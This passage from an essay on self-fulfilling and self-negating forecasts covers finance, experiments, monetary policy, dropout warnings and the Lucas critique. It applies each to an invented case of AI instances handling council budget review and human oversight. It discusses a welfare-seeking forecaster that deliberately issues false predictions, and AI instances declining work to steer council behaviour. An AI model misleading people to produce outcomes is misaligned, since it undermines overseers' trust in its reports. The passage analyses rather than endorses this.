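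The formula fitted option prices less well after 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. It assumes that share prices move smoothly and with constant volatility, which makes such a fall practically impossible. Running the formula backwards gives the volatility implied by an option's market price. If the formula is right, options on the same share index that differ only in their fixed price should all imply the same volatility. Before the crash they roughly did. Ever since, options that pay out after a steep fall have implied a noticeably higher volatility, because sellers charge extra for the risk of another crash. Traders still use the formula to quote and compare prices, but they put a different volatility into it for each option.

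Option theory may even have contributed to the crash. Many large funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy that imitated a protective option by selling as prices fell. One fund can do this without affecting the market, but when many do it on the same day, they drive prices down further, which forces them to sell still more. Economists disagree about how much of the fall this explains. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* uses its title word for cases where using a model undermines the model's assumptions, and it opens with Black–Scholes. A trader in 1986 could have pointed to years of accurate prices as evidence for the formula, but could not have told from that record how much of the accuracy came from traders using it, or whether it would last through a day when they all had to sell.

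### Experiments with made-up forecasts

Researchers can't observe how markets would have behaved in the 1970s without the formula, because there was no control group. In an experiment, they can invent the forecast, which rules out the possibility that it came true because it was already correct.

Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts tested something close to a self-fulfilling forecast in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). On their website, 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some participants saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Salganik and Watts later inverted the ranking for some of them, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inverted ranking did not hold for the market as a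 whole. Popularity also became a worse guide to how appealing a song was, and people downloaded fewer songs in total. A download count records past choices, but visitors seem to have used it as a forecast of what they would like.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used a sham AI that made no real predictions in four studies with 1,305 participants. They adapted Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the participant will take both. The participant does not know the prediction, and the boxes are already filled, so taking both always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

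In the first study, 41 of 100 people who believed an AI had made a prediction left the dollar in Box A, compared with 26 of 100 who were told a random wheel had filled Box B. In the second study, with 601 people, the figures were 42–45% with the AI and about 15% with a random device. Chatting with a language model beforehand made no significant difference. Across the 801 participants in both studies, Naito and Shirado found that the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), raising the share who gave it up from roughly 18% to 43%. The cost depended on what was in Box B. If 43% of people give up $1, average earnings fall by about 11% when taking both boxes would have paid $4, and by 43% when it would have paid $1.

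Naito and Shirado suggest that these participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Someone who reasons "if I take only Box B, the AI will have foreseen it" may expect to find $3 there. With these payoffs, leaving the dollar can be rational on this reasoning only for someone who believes the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who left the dollar did not rate it significantly higher than those who took it. So, as Naito and Shirado acknowledge, belief in the AI's accuracy does not by itself explain the choice.

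The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In the third study, 303 people read about everyday situations with the same structure, such as whether to decline a job interview because another employer may have predicted that they would. They made the choice equivalent to taking only Box B in 27% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

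In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For half, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both boxes. Although these predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. All of the improvement came from the second group, where more and more people took both boxes. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and note that an observer who looked only at the accuracy could conclude that the AI was getting better at prediction.

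These people may have changed their behaviour for a more ordinary reason. Box B was empty for them in every round, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing and had a good reason to take both next time. They might have learned this just as quickly if a random device had left the box empty, but the fourth study had no such comparison group. The first two studies are therefore better evidence that the mere presence of an AI prediction changes what people do. The fourth study shows that when a forecast also determines what people get paid, it can become more accurate without the forecaster getting any better.

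### Do gloomy forecasts about AI bring about what they describe?

In 2026, Robert Shiller, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2013, publicly warned that frenzied fears of AI taking every job could become self-fulfilling (Cirrone, 2026, *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, Fox Business). He thought the fears were warranted but needed tempering.

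Expecting job losses could help cause them. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may spend less, and shops and restaurants that sell less may then cut staff. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues suggested. Each step is plausible, but the effect could be tiny compared with that of the technology itself.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) argues in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that technology executives who make alarming predictions are mostly after power and sales. In her view, a prediction is often a disguised order, and people who believe it uncritically are "obeying in advance". She advises readers to ask who benefits if they believe a forecast and what evidence supports it.

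That is sensible advice, but a forecaster's motives don't determine whether the forecast is true. An executive with shares to sell may still be right about the danger. Véliz also writes that predictions can fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act on them. This is too strong, because a video platform's predictions can fulfil themselves without any viewer knowing about them.

Véliz's essay is an argument without measurements, and Shiller's warning is about what could happen. The experiments show that a made-up prediction can shift a choice about a dollar, and that a false ranking can shift downloads of a song. Careers and hiring plans involve far more money and time, and people have many other sources of information about them. To find out whether gloomy forecasts affect those decisions in a similar way, researchers could randomly choose which students or firms see a forecast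 about AI and jobs, then follow both groups for a few years. Some who saw the forecast might give up on a threatened occupation, while others might train harder or press for laws to protect it.

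## Warnings that prevent the harm they predict

A bookkeeper who reads that AI will soon do all bookkeeping might retrain as a nurse. If enough others do the same, the predicted mass unemployment among bookkeepers never happens, and the forecast looks alarmist even though it helped prevent the harm. The predicted harm also fails to occur when the danger was never real, so the outcome alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

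Warnings that prevent the harm they predict distort any ranking of forecasters by accuracy. Suppose an analyst issues ten warnings, and all ten harms would have happened if nobody had acted. People act in time to prevent seven of them, so only three warnings come true and the analyst scores 30%. A colleague who gave the same ten warnings to people who ignored them would have scored 100%.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare epidemic modellers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and starts exercising. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. The comparison is a little generous to the modellers, because doctors know what happened to thousands of patients who ignored such advice, whereas the Imperial College team had no data on a Britain that carried on as before.

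A warning that looks wrong can also discredit the next one. In autumn 2020 the British government's scientific advisers called with growing urgency for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues raise the possibility that the controversy over the Imperial projections was one reason.

### Signals that lose their content when people act on them

Economists met this problem when they looked for early signs of inflation. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, gives a very simple model:

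inflation = s + u + e

Suppose inflation equals s + u + e, where s is an indicator that the central bank can see in advance, u is the effect of the bank's policy, and e is unpredictable noise. The bank keeps inflation steadiest by setting u = −s. If the indicator implies three extra points of inflation, the bank sets policy to remove three points. Inflation then equals e, and a statistician who compares past inflation with the indicator finds no relation. The statistician might advise the bank to stop watching the indicator, but if the bank did so, inflation would start to follow it again.

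In this model the indicator still works, because it moves whether or not the bank offsets the inflation. Woodford warns that indicators based on investors' expectations are less reliable. If investors expect the bank to prevent a bout of inflation, their forecasts don't move and the bank gets no warning.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) studies a central bank that uses private forecasts to set policy. Under strict targeting, the bank adjusts policy until private forecasters predict, say, 2% inflation. If this worked, the forecast would be 2% whatever shocks had hit the economy, so the bank could no longer use it to tell how much to adjust. But without the right adjustment, inflation would not be 2%, and forecasters would have no reason to predict it. The paper shows that strict targeting typically leaves no rational-expectations equilibrium, so no set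 of forecasts would be right on average.

A central bank that responds strongly to the forecast, without targeting it strictly, has a milder version of the problem. Suppose a shock would add two points to inflation, and the bank's policy lowers inflation by nine points for every point the forecast is above 2%. The forecast then rises by only 0.2 points, and a 0.1-point error in it would change the policy's effect on inflation by 0.9 points. Bernanke and Woodford also find that forecast-based rules in general are prone to indeterminacy, in which several paths of inflation would each fit people's expectations. They conclude that a central bank can use private forecasts but ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

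### A price that means two things

*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses the same circularity for anyone who uses a market price to decide whether to step in. Its examples include company boards, which may replace a chief executive when the share price is low, and bank regulators.

Suppose a regulator wants to step in if a bank is worth less than $50 million, and stepping in adds $20 million to its value. Above $50 million, the improvement doesn't justify the effort. Traders know what the bank is worth now, and they pay what it will be worth after the regulator has decided. A weak bank worth $40 million trades at $60 million because traders expect a rescue, which is the same price they pay for a sound bank worth $60 million that they expect the regulator to leave alone. A regulator who sees a price of $60 million therefore can't tell whether the bank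 is worth $40 million or $60 million without intervention.

No fixed reaction to that price solves the problem. Traders would pay $80 million for the sound bank if the regulator always stepped in at $60 million, and only $40 million for the weak one if it never did. If the regulator tossed a coin, they would pay $50 million for the weak bank and $70 million for the sound one. Those prices would reveal which bank was weak, so the regulator would rescue only that one, and both prices would return to $60 million. No price is consistent with the reaction to it, as with the threshold responses that have no fixed point. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

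The regulator can tell the two banks apart if it has information of its own, independent of the market. If its examiners can value the bank to within $5 million, their estimate will be between $35 million and $45 million for the weak bank and between $55 million and $65 million for the sound one. The regulator can then use the estimate and the price together to identify the bank. If the examiners can be off by $15 million, an estimate of $50 million fits both banks. In this example, their largest possible error has to be under $10 million, half of what the intervention adds. So the regulator can't replace examiners with market prices, even though the traders in the model know everything.

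Bond and colleagues consider other remedies. A regulator with moderately good information may step in too often if it watches only the share price, and too rarely if it watches only the price of the bank's debt. Watching both prices or publishing the examiners' estimate in advance removes these errors, but neither helps a regulator with poor information. Another option is a prediction market on the intervention itself. In the example, a contract that pays $1 if the regulator steps in would trade near $1 for the weak bank and near zero for the sound one.

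There is some evidence that prices behave this way. Bond and colleagues cite research in which the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor examination, presumably because investors expected supervisors to force improvements. Davis, Korenok and Prescott, in *An experimental analysis of contingent capital triggering mechanisms*, ran laboratory experiments on bonds that convert into shares when a bank gets into trouble. They compared a fixed price trigger, regulators who watched prices, and regulators who also had a prediction market. Prescott and Price (2012) write in *Experimenting with contingent capital triggers* that such experiments suggest price triggers would make prices more volatile and mistaken conversions more likely.

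Traders may also put less information into the price to begin with. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that speculators have less reason to trade on what they know if the government will correct the problem. Someone who discovers that a bank is weak gains little by betting against it if a rescue will push the price back up.

AI instances that consult a market could make the same mistake. Suppose traders put the probability that the hundred councils' budget oversight will fail at 10%. The price could be low because few councils plan to delegate, or because 80 do and traders expect their AI instances to decline. In the second case, instances that took the low price as permission to help would remove the reason for it. To avoid this, they would need information besides the price about how many councils plan to delegate.

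### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Dropout warnings are meant to prevent the dropouts they predict. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) write in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that a high-risk label "ought to be a self-negating prophecy". They studied one of the largest dropout warning systems. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, such as test scores and family income, to estimate the student's probability of finishing high school on time. Schools could see this estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

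The outcomes alone support contradictory readings. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and under 70% of high-risk students, so the warnings seem to have come true. But the scores were also too pessimistic. Roughly 80% of White students with a score of around 0.35 graduated on time, which could mean that the warnings led schools to help many students who would otherwise not have done so.

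Perdomo and colleagues estimated the labels' effect with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The system added a margin of error of about 0.03 to each student's score and labelled the student high risk if the result was below 0.785. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk students first. Students with adjusted scores of 0.784 and 0.786 were practically alike but got different labels, so if graduation rates jumped at the cutoff, the label would be the likely cause.

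Among 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, being labeled high risk instead of moderate risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A gain of five points would be valuable, since it is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

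Even an effect of 11.6 points would explain only about a quarter of the gap between a score of 0.35 and a graduation rate of 80%. The label may matter more for students far below the cutoff, where this method can't measure its effect, but most of the gap probably comes from a badly calibrated model. Crediting the schools with the whole gap would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the warnings.

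A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it and the action works. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for using the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did for students. Perdomo and colleagues think schools may have lacked guidance and resources, and that the main difficulty is finding help that reliably changes students' lives. They also cite a federal trial that randomly gave about half of 73 schools a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the trial found no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

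The 4.8 points are a net effect. If the high-risk label discouraged some students while schools helped others, the two effects would partly cancel. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former student objects to the label because "you're already labeling them" and not giving them a chance.

The Covid-19 models offer nothing comparable to the Wisconsin case, which had a sharp cutoff with thousands of students near it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues point out that people who cut their contacts early may have been reacting to the models' projections or simply to reports of rising infections, and it is hard to tell which. Comparing deaths with the projection for the policies the government actually adopted is a fairer test than comparing them with the worst-case projection. But most of the models left out voluntary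 changes in behaviour, so even that projection could be wrong for reasons unrelated to how the virus spreads.

### When trust depends on past accuracy

People may stop listening to warnings after several appear to have failed. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) includes this effect in a model of collective risk. Each member of a group can give up part of their money to help prevent a disaster, and if too few contribute, everyone risks losing the rest. A forecaster announces who will contribute, and each member weighs the announcement against their own expectations.

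Trust is the weight a member gives to the forecaster, and the member updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose a member's trust starts at 0.5. The forecaster assigned a probability of 0.9 to what the other members then did, while the member's own estimate was 0.6. Trust rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. Members contribute only if they think their contribution is likely enough to decide the outcome.

Suppose all 100 councils reason this way and fully trust the forecaster. Each council loses something by keeping human reviewers, but less than it would expect to lose if regional oversight failed. Oversight survives if at least 40 councils keep their reviewers. If the forecaster names exactly 40 councils that will do so, each of them sees 39 others on the list and keeps its reviewers, because one more is needed. The other 60 see that 40 are enough, so they delegate. The forecast comes true and oversight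 survives.

If the forecaster predicts that only 39 councils will keep their human reviewers, each of those sees 38 others, concludes that it can't save oversight alone, and delegates. The other 61 each see 39 and keep their reviewers. Oversight survives, but the forecast was wrong about every council. If the forecaster corrects it by naming those 61, every council concludes that enough others will keep their reviewers, and all 100 delegate. The forecaster then predicts that no council will keep its reviewers, and that forecast stays accurate indefinitely.

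If the starting number is anything other than 39 or 40, all 100 councils delegate at once. Góis and colleagues prove that when the first forecast is random and the forecaster keeps retraining on the latest behaviour, cooperation falls to zero with a probability that approaches one as the group grows. The proof assumes full trust and a single group whose members all affect one another. Real councils might be cautious and keep their reviewers even when they don't expect to be decisive, which would make the collapse less likely.

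With 100 councils, one forecast is both accurate and good for everyone, but some groups have no such forecast. Góis and colleagues give the example of three people in a line, each dependent only on immediate neighbours. Each end person is safe only if both they and the middle person contribute, while the middle person is safe if any two of the three do. Everyone is therefore safe only if all three contribute. But if the middle person hears that both end people will contribute, they expect to be safe anyway and keep their money. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody contributes. The forecaster can save everyone only by falsely predicting that one of the end people won't contribute.

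Every false forecast reduces people's trust in the forecaster. In this example, a forecaster that aims for the best outcome will often mislead people while they still believe it, then rebuild their trust before misleading them again. In simulated networks of 20 people, forecasters trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was low. Forecasters trained for welfare did better but were less accurate, and training them required knowing how people make decisions.

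The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, whom Góis and colleagues discuss, contrasts two ways of handling forecasts that change outcomes. Modellers can try to forecast accurately by including people's reactions, or they can count a forecast's effects as part of its merit. Van Basshuysen and colleagues, who include Khosrowi, propose limiting the second approach so that people may consider a model's effects when they judge it afterwards, but modellers should not build or choose a model to produce those effects. An AI that followed this rule would not exaggerate the danger to budget oversight to frighten councils into keeping their reviewers.

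### Scoring a warning that the councils heeded

Suppose an AI warns that oversight will fail because 80 councils plan to delegate budget review. A year later only 45 have done so, and oversight survives. Several explanations fit this result. The warning may have succeeded by persuading 35 councils to change their plans. The AI may have been mistaken because many of the 80 were never serious. Or the danger may have been real, but the supplier doubled its price and put the councils off, so the warning made no difference.

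When people act on a warning, the outcome can reveal little about how serious the danger was. Suppose an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the danger was serious, with an 80% chance that oversight would fail if nobody acted, or slight, with a 10% chance. If nobody acts and oversight survives, the auditor should lower the probability that the danger was serious from 50% to about 18%. But if the councils respond so well that the chance of failure falls to 5% whether the danger was serious or slight, survival isn't evidence for either, and the auditor should stay at 50%. If the developer still counted the warning as an error in training, the AI could learn to stop giving useful warnings.

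The same reasoning can excuse bad forecasters, who can claim credit whenever the harm doesn't happen. To check such a claim, auditors need evidence besides the outcome. They could ask every council to write down its plans before any council hears the warning, then give the warning to a random half first. If those councils drop their plans more often than the rest, the warning is probably the reason, provided the two halves haven't been talking to each other.

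Even this would not show that oversight would have failed if 80 councils had delegated, because nobody observed that case. Auditors would need evidence from regions where more than 60 councils delegated. A conditional forecast, such as "oversight will fail if more than 60 councils delegate", would not become false if only 45 did, but that outcome would not confirm it either.

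## The Lucas critique and AI policies

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that relations estimated under one policy can change when the policy does. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and it can apply to AI policies. Suppose auditors found records showing that oversight had failed in most regions where more than 60 councils had delegated budget review to AI instances, which did the work without objecting. If the instances now decline the work or flag the danger, councils may change how much they delegate and how carefully they check, so the old records could be a poor guide to how often oversight will fail.

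Lucas criticised the large forecasting models of his day, whose equations linked spending, investment, wages and prices. Economists estimated the coefficients mostly from data since 1947. To evaluate a policy, they put new values for taxes or the money supply into the equations and calculated the result, assuming that the coefficients would stay the same. But the coefficients summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, then their decisions, then the coefficients. Better data would not help, because even a perfect estimate describes how people behaved under the old policy.

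Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. He attributed this to forecasters constantly re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors, which lets them track slowly drifting coefficients. A good short-term forecasting record is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried.

### Inflation that people come to expect

Lucas showed how policy advice could be wrong even when it was based on a real pattern in past data. In that data, output was higher and unemployment lower when inflation was high, so many models implied that a government could keep output permanently higher by accepting more inflation.

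In his example, sellers work in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own goods but not the general price level. They want to produce more if their own price has risen relative to others, but not if all prices have risen together. When their price is unexpectedly high, they have to guess how much of the surprise is relative. Averaged over all markets, this gives

output − trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation), where θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

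Here β is how strongly sellers respond to a relative price, τ² is the variance of relative prices, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Sellers attribute a fraction θ of any price surprise to relative prices.

Let β be 1 and the two variances be equal, so θ is 0.5. Inflation has varied around 2% for years, and people expect 2%. When it is 4%, output is 1% above trend, and when it is 0%, output is 1% below. An economist who plots these years finds a straight line, with output half a point higher for each extra point of inflation. The government concludes from this line that 6% inflation will keep output 2% above trend.

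This works in the first year, because people still expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, that rate no longer surprises them and output returns to trend. The line has shifted, and 4% inflation would now put output 1% below trend. To keep output 2% above trend, the government would have to exceed expectations by four points every year. If people always expected last year's rate, that would mean inflation of 10%, then 14%. But they would soon learn to expect the increases as well.

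The slope can change too. If the government's attempts make the general price level erratic enough to triple σ², θ falls to 0.25. Sellers have learned that a high price usually means general inflation, so each surprise raises output half as much as before.

The critique also allows for policies that have a larger effect than predicted. Lucas also examined tax credits for companies that buy equipment. Existing estimates assumed that companies expected any credit to be permanent. But a company that expects a credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy now. Using typical values for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always brief credit could raise the desired stock of equipment by about seven times as much as the standard method predicted. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the increase was about 4.5 times the prediction.

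### Reacting to a rule instead of a forecast

The depositors in Merton's bank run reacted to a prediction, whereas Lucas's sellers react to the government's policy. The line would shift even if economists kept their forecasts secret. The Lucas critique therefore applies even to Grunberg and Modigliani's private forecasts, which don't influence the outcomes they predict. Perdomo places Lucas in the same tradition as Morgenstern and Simon, and in both problems someone's choice does change the data that would be used to judge it. But while an analyst who knows how people respond to forecasts can look for one that comes true, predicting the effects of a new policy requires knowing how behaviour depends on the policy.

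An AI can face both problems at once. If an instance declines budget work whenever it forecasts a risk of failure above a cutoff, it is following a standing rule. Councils can learn this rule from experience without seeing the forecasts, and plan around it by finding another supplier or wording their requests differently.

Lucas thought that people's responses are more predictable when they understand the rule. If officials make a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern slowly or mistake it for noise, and nobody can forecast how they will react. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". His claim was that economists have no scientific way to evaluate unannounced discretion in advance, not that fixed rules lead to better results than discretion. By the same argument, a developer could more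 easily predict how councils will respond to a published rule about flagging than to case-by-case judgements they can't anticipate.

### How a protective policy could weaken oversight

The following invented numbers illustrate the problem. Let oversight be the percentage of serious budget errors that a council's own staff would catch unaided, and suppose it starts at 80%. Each percentage point of review work that the council delegates to the AI lowers oversight by b points. As long as the AI never flags problems, staff know that they are the only safeguard, and b is 0.2. Delegating 40% of the work then lowers oversight by 8 points, to 72%.

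The developer now trains the AI to flag problems. Staff come to expect it to flag most of them, so they relax, and b rises to 0.6. The same 40 points of delegation then reduce oversight by 24 points, to 56%.

An analyst with data only from the earlier period would miss this. Suppose the flags also lead the council to delegate 20 points instead of 40. The analyst predicts, using the old b of 0.2, that the loss will fall from 8 points to 4. But b is now 0.6, so the loss rises to 12. The policy would protect the staff's own ability only if delegation fell below about 13 points.

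*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) studies this kind of reversal in computer security, where attackers adapt to the rule a defender uses to decide which flaws to fix first. It scores each rule against attackers' past behaviour and against the behaviour the rule provokes, and examines when the two methods rank a pair of rules differently. In the council's case, flagging has a smaller loss than silence on the old data (4 points against 8) but a larger one under the actual response (12 against 8).

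*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people, organisations and other AI systems change in response to a deployed AI, so the AI partly creates the conditions it operates in. For example, when a company starts screening job applications by algorithm, candidates may rewrite their résumés and recruiters may change their criteria.

Relaxing can also be sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) point out that people may put in less effort because AI lets them make good decisions with less. In the illustration, staff who have relaxed miss 44% of errors, compared with 28% before. But if the AI independently flags half of all errors, 22% get past both. Fewer errors get through than before as long as the AI flags more than about 36% of them. If it flags only 30% while staff believe it flags most, about 31% get through, and the policy has made the accounts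 less reliable as well as the staff less able. Even when the accounts improve, staff are less able to challenge the AI, which is a loss for a region that needs people who can.

### Evidence that people relax

Psychologists and engineers were studying this reaction long before language models existed. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) uses the term "automation complacency" for people becoming so comfortable with a technology that they expect it to work without knowing whether it will. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it.

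In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. His model predicted that people would put in less effort as the AI improved, so a very good AI could lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. According to Ethan Mollick's summary, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with high-quality AI did make worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

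*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a much weaker effect in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely reduced the quality of their own information. Their larger mistake was giving the AI's estimate too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

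Neither experiment included an automatic check that people might rely on to catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose work went through automated checks. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, contained a defect that the checks missed in others, and visibly failed the checks in the rest. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the defects that had passed the checks, while feeling highly confident, sometimes because they ran only generic tests or misread evidence of the defect.

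Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the AI's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another said a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". Besides identifying problems, flags might therefore remind people to check the AI's work, but they might also lead people to treat everything without a flag as safe.

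All 36 programmers worked with the automated checks, so the experiment can't show how many more defects they would have found without them. It also covered only a few tasks, so it can't show whether skills might fade over years of delegated work. The evidence makes a rise in b plausible, but nobody has measured whether it would triple. Researchers could test this more directly by telling some councils that the AI flags most problems and others that it flags none, then planting errors in the accounts and counting how many the staff find.

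### Does the critique matter in practice?

Most economists accepted Lucas's logic, but evidence that it mattered was slow to appear. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited the 1976 paper and found virtually none that supported it with data. They also reported several relations that had stayed stable when policy changed, including the demand for money in the UK.

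The US Federal Reserve seemed to have changed how it set interest rates around 1980, yet simple equations that ignored expectations often looked stable across the change. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain why. He simulated economies in which the Lucas critique held by construction, because people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule. Each simulation ran for 30 years under one rule and 30 under another. He fitted the simple equations to each half and applied a standard test for a change in their coefficients.

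The test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the economies with forward-looking people and a new rule, the median detection rate was 6% of simulations and the highest was 15.8%. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45%. The coefficients had changed, but usually by too little to matter for policy. Rudebusch warned that these results would not make the equations safe for judging policies outside historical experience.

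Other economists blamed the tests. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) found that a common test could not detect the problem in small samples even when it was important. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) noted that the usual tests also assume that random errors are equally large before and after the change. In the paper's simulations, the central bank at first responds so weakly to inflation that many different paths of inflation are consistent with people's expectations. It then responds strongly enough to leave only one. This makes the economy much more stable, which hides the change in the coefficients. The standard test detected the change at most 10% of the time for output and inflation, and a test that corrected for the smaller errors detected it about five times as often. The corrected tests also found a change in US data.

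Rudebusch had excluded such a shift by assuming a stronger response to inflation in the first period than economists had estimated. When Lubik and Surico simulated a milder change, from one strict rule to a stricter one, correcting the tests made less difference. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Small changes in policy can leave old relations nearly intact, but a change that alters what kinds of expectations people can hold may not.

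The economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha made a similar argument for policy changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites their argument to defend using past data for small interventions. A slight change in how confident an AI must be before it flags a problem might count as small, but a change from almost never flagging problems to flagging most of them would not, especially if the developer updates every copy of the model on the same day.

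*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) discusses a condition, proposed by Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, under which past data can also be used to predict the effects of a larger change. People must care only about what they expect the policymaker to do, and not about the rule behind it. Their past reactions to news about future policy can then be used to predict their reaction to a new rule. The councils would need records of how staff behaved when they came to expect more or fewer flags. A period in which the AI hardly ever flagged anything contains few such records.

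### What a forecast can hold constant

The usual reply to Lucas is to build a structural model, which estimates the factors underlying people's decisions that should stay the same under a new policy. In the inflation example, these are the variance of relative prices and β, which depends on technology and tastes. Expected inflation and σ² depend on the policy, so the model has to recalculate them for each policy.

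A council's structural model might start with the cost of checking. Suppose the AI makes an error in 10% of the items it processes, a missed error costs the council $10,000, and a check costs $400 and always finds the error. If the AI flags nothing, each check avoids $1,000 in losses on average, so staff check everything. If it flags 80% of errors, then out of 100 items it flags 8, and the remaining 92 contain 2 errors. Checking one of those 92 avoids only about $217 in losses on average, less than the check costs. Staff would stop checking unflagged items once they expected the AI to flag more than 62.5% of errors. Records from the years without flags would show staff checking everything, however many years they covered. An analyst who knew the error rate and the two costs could still predict the sudden drop in checking.

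The prediction is only as good as the model's account of why people check. Real staff might keep checking out of professional pride, or stop much sooner because the work is dull. Macroeconomists have had the same problem with structural models. In *Are Deep Parameters Stable*, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer asked whether the supposedly constant quantities are constant, and Rudebusch reports that they rejected stability for a very forward-looking model. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado found drift in most parameters of a modern model built from the choices of households and firms. A structural model's assumption of stability is more plausible than assuming that behaviour itself stays constant, but it still needs testing.

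Agarwal and colleagues tested such an assumption. They estimated how often people classify a statement correctly at each probability the AI might show them, and assumed that this function would stay the same regardless of which cases the AI handled alone and how much it disclosed about the rest. They used the function to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tried all five in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. They also used the function to estimate the effect of replacing the original AI, GPT-4o, with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, without running a new experiment on people. That step is riskier if people who work with a stronger AI for months come to trust it more or lose practice.

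They contrast their success with an attempt at the US Air Force Academy, where researchers used past data to assign students to squadrons in a way they expected to raise performance. It failed because the researchers did not account for students forming their own peer groups within the squadrons. The stable quantity in the data was the effect of the peers students actually spent time with, and the new policy changed who those peers were.

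An AI forecasting the effects of delegation could reasonably hold constant how long a trained person needs to trace an error through a set of accounts, how long it takes to train a replacement, and what the law requires councils to check. Better tools or new laws could change these, but a rule about flagging probably would not change them directly. The AI could use a measured function like Agarwal and colleagues' for a short time, in similar work. It should not hold constant b, the share of councils that delegate, how often staff check, or how many councils heed a flag, because these depend on what people expect the AI to do.

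In a real region, even the limit of 60 councils might change. Suppose it came from past data showing that the region needs 40 councils with working human reviewers. If those reviewers come to rely on AI instances elsewhere to raise the alarm, and each does only four-fifths as much checking, the region needs 50 such councils. Oversight would then fail once more than 50 councils delegate, and an AI still using the old limit would consider 55 delegating councils safe.

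## Performative prediction in machine learning

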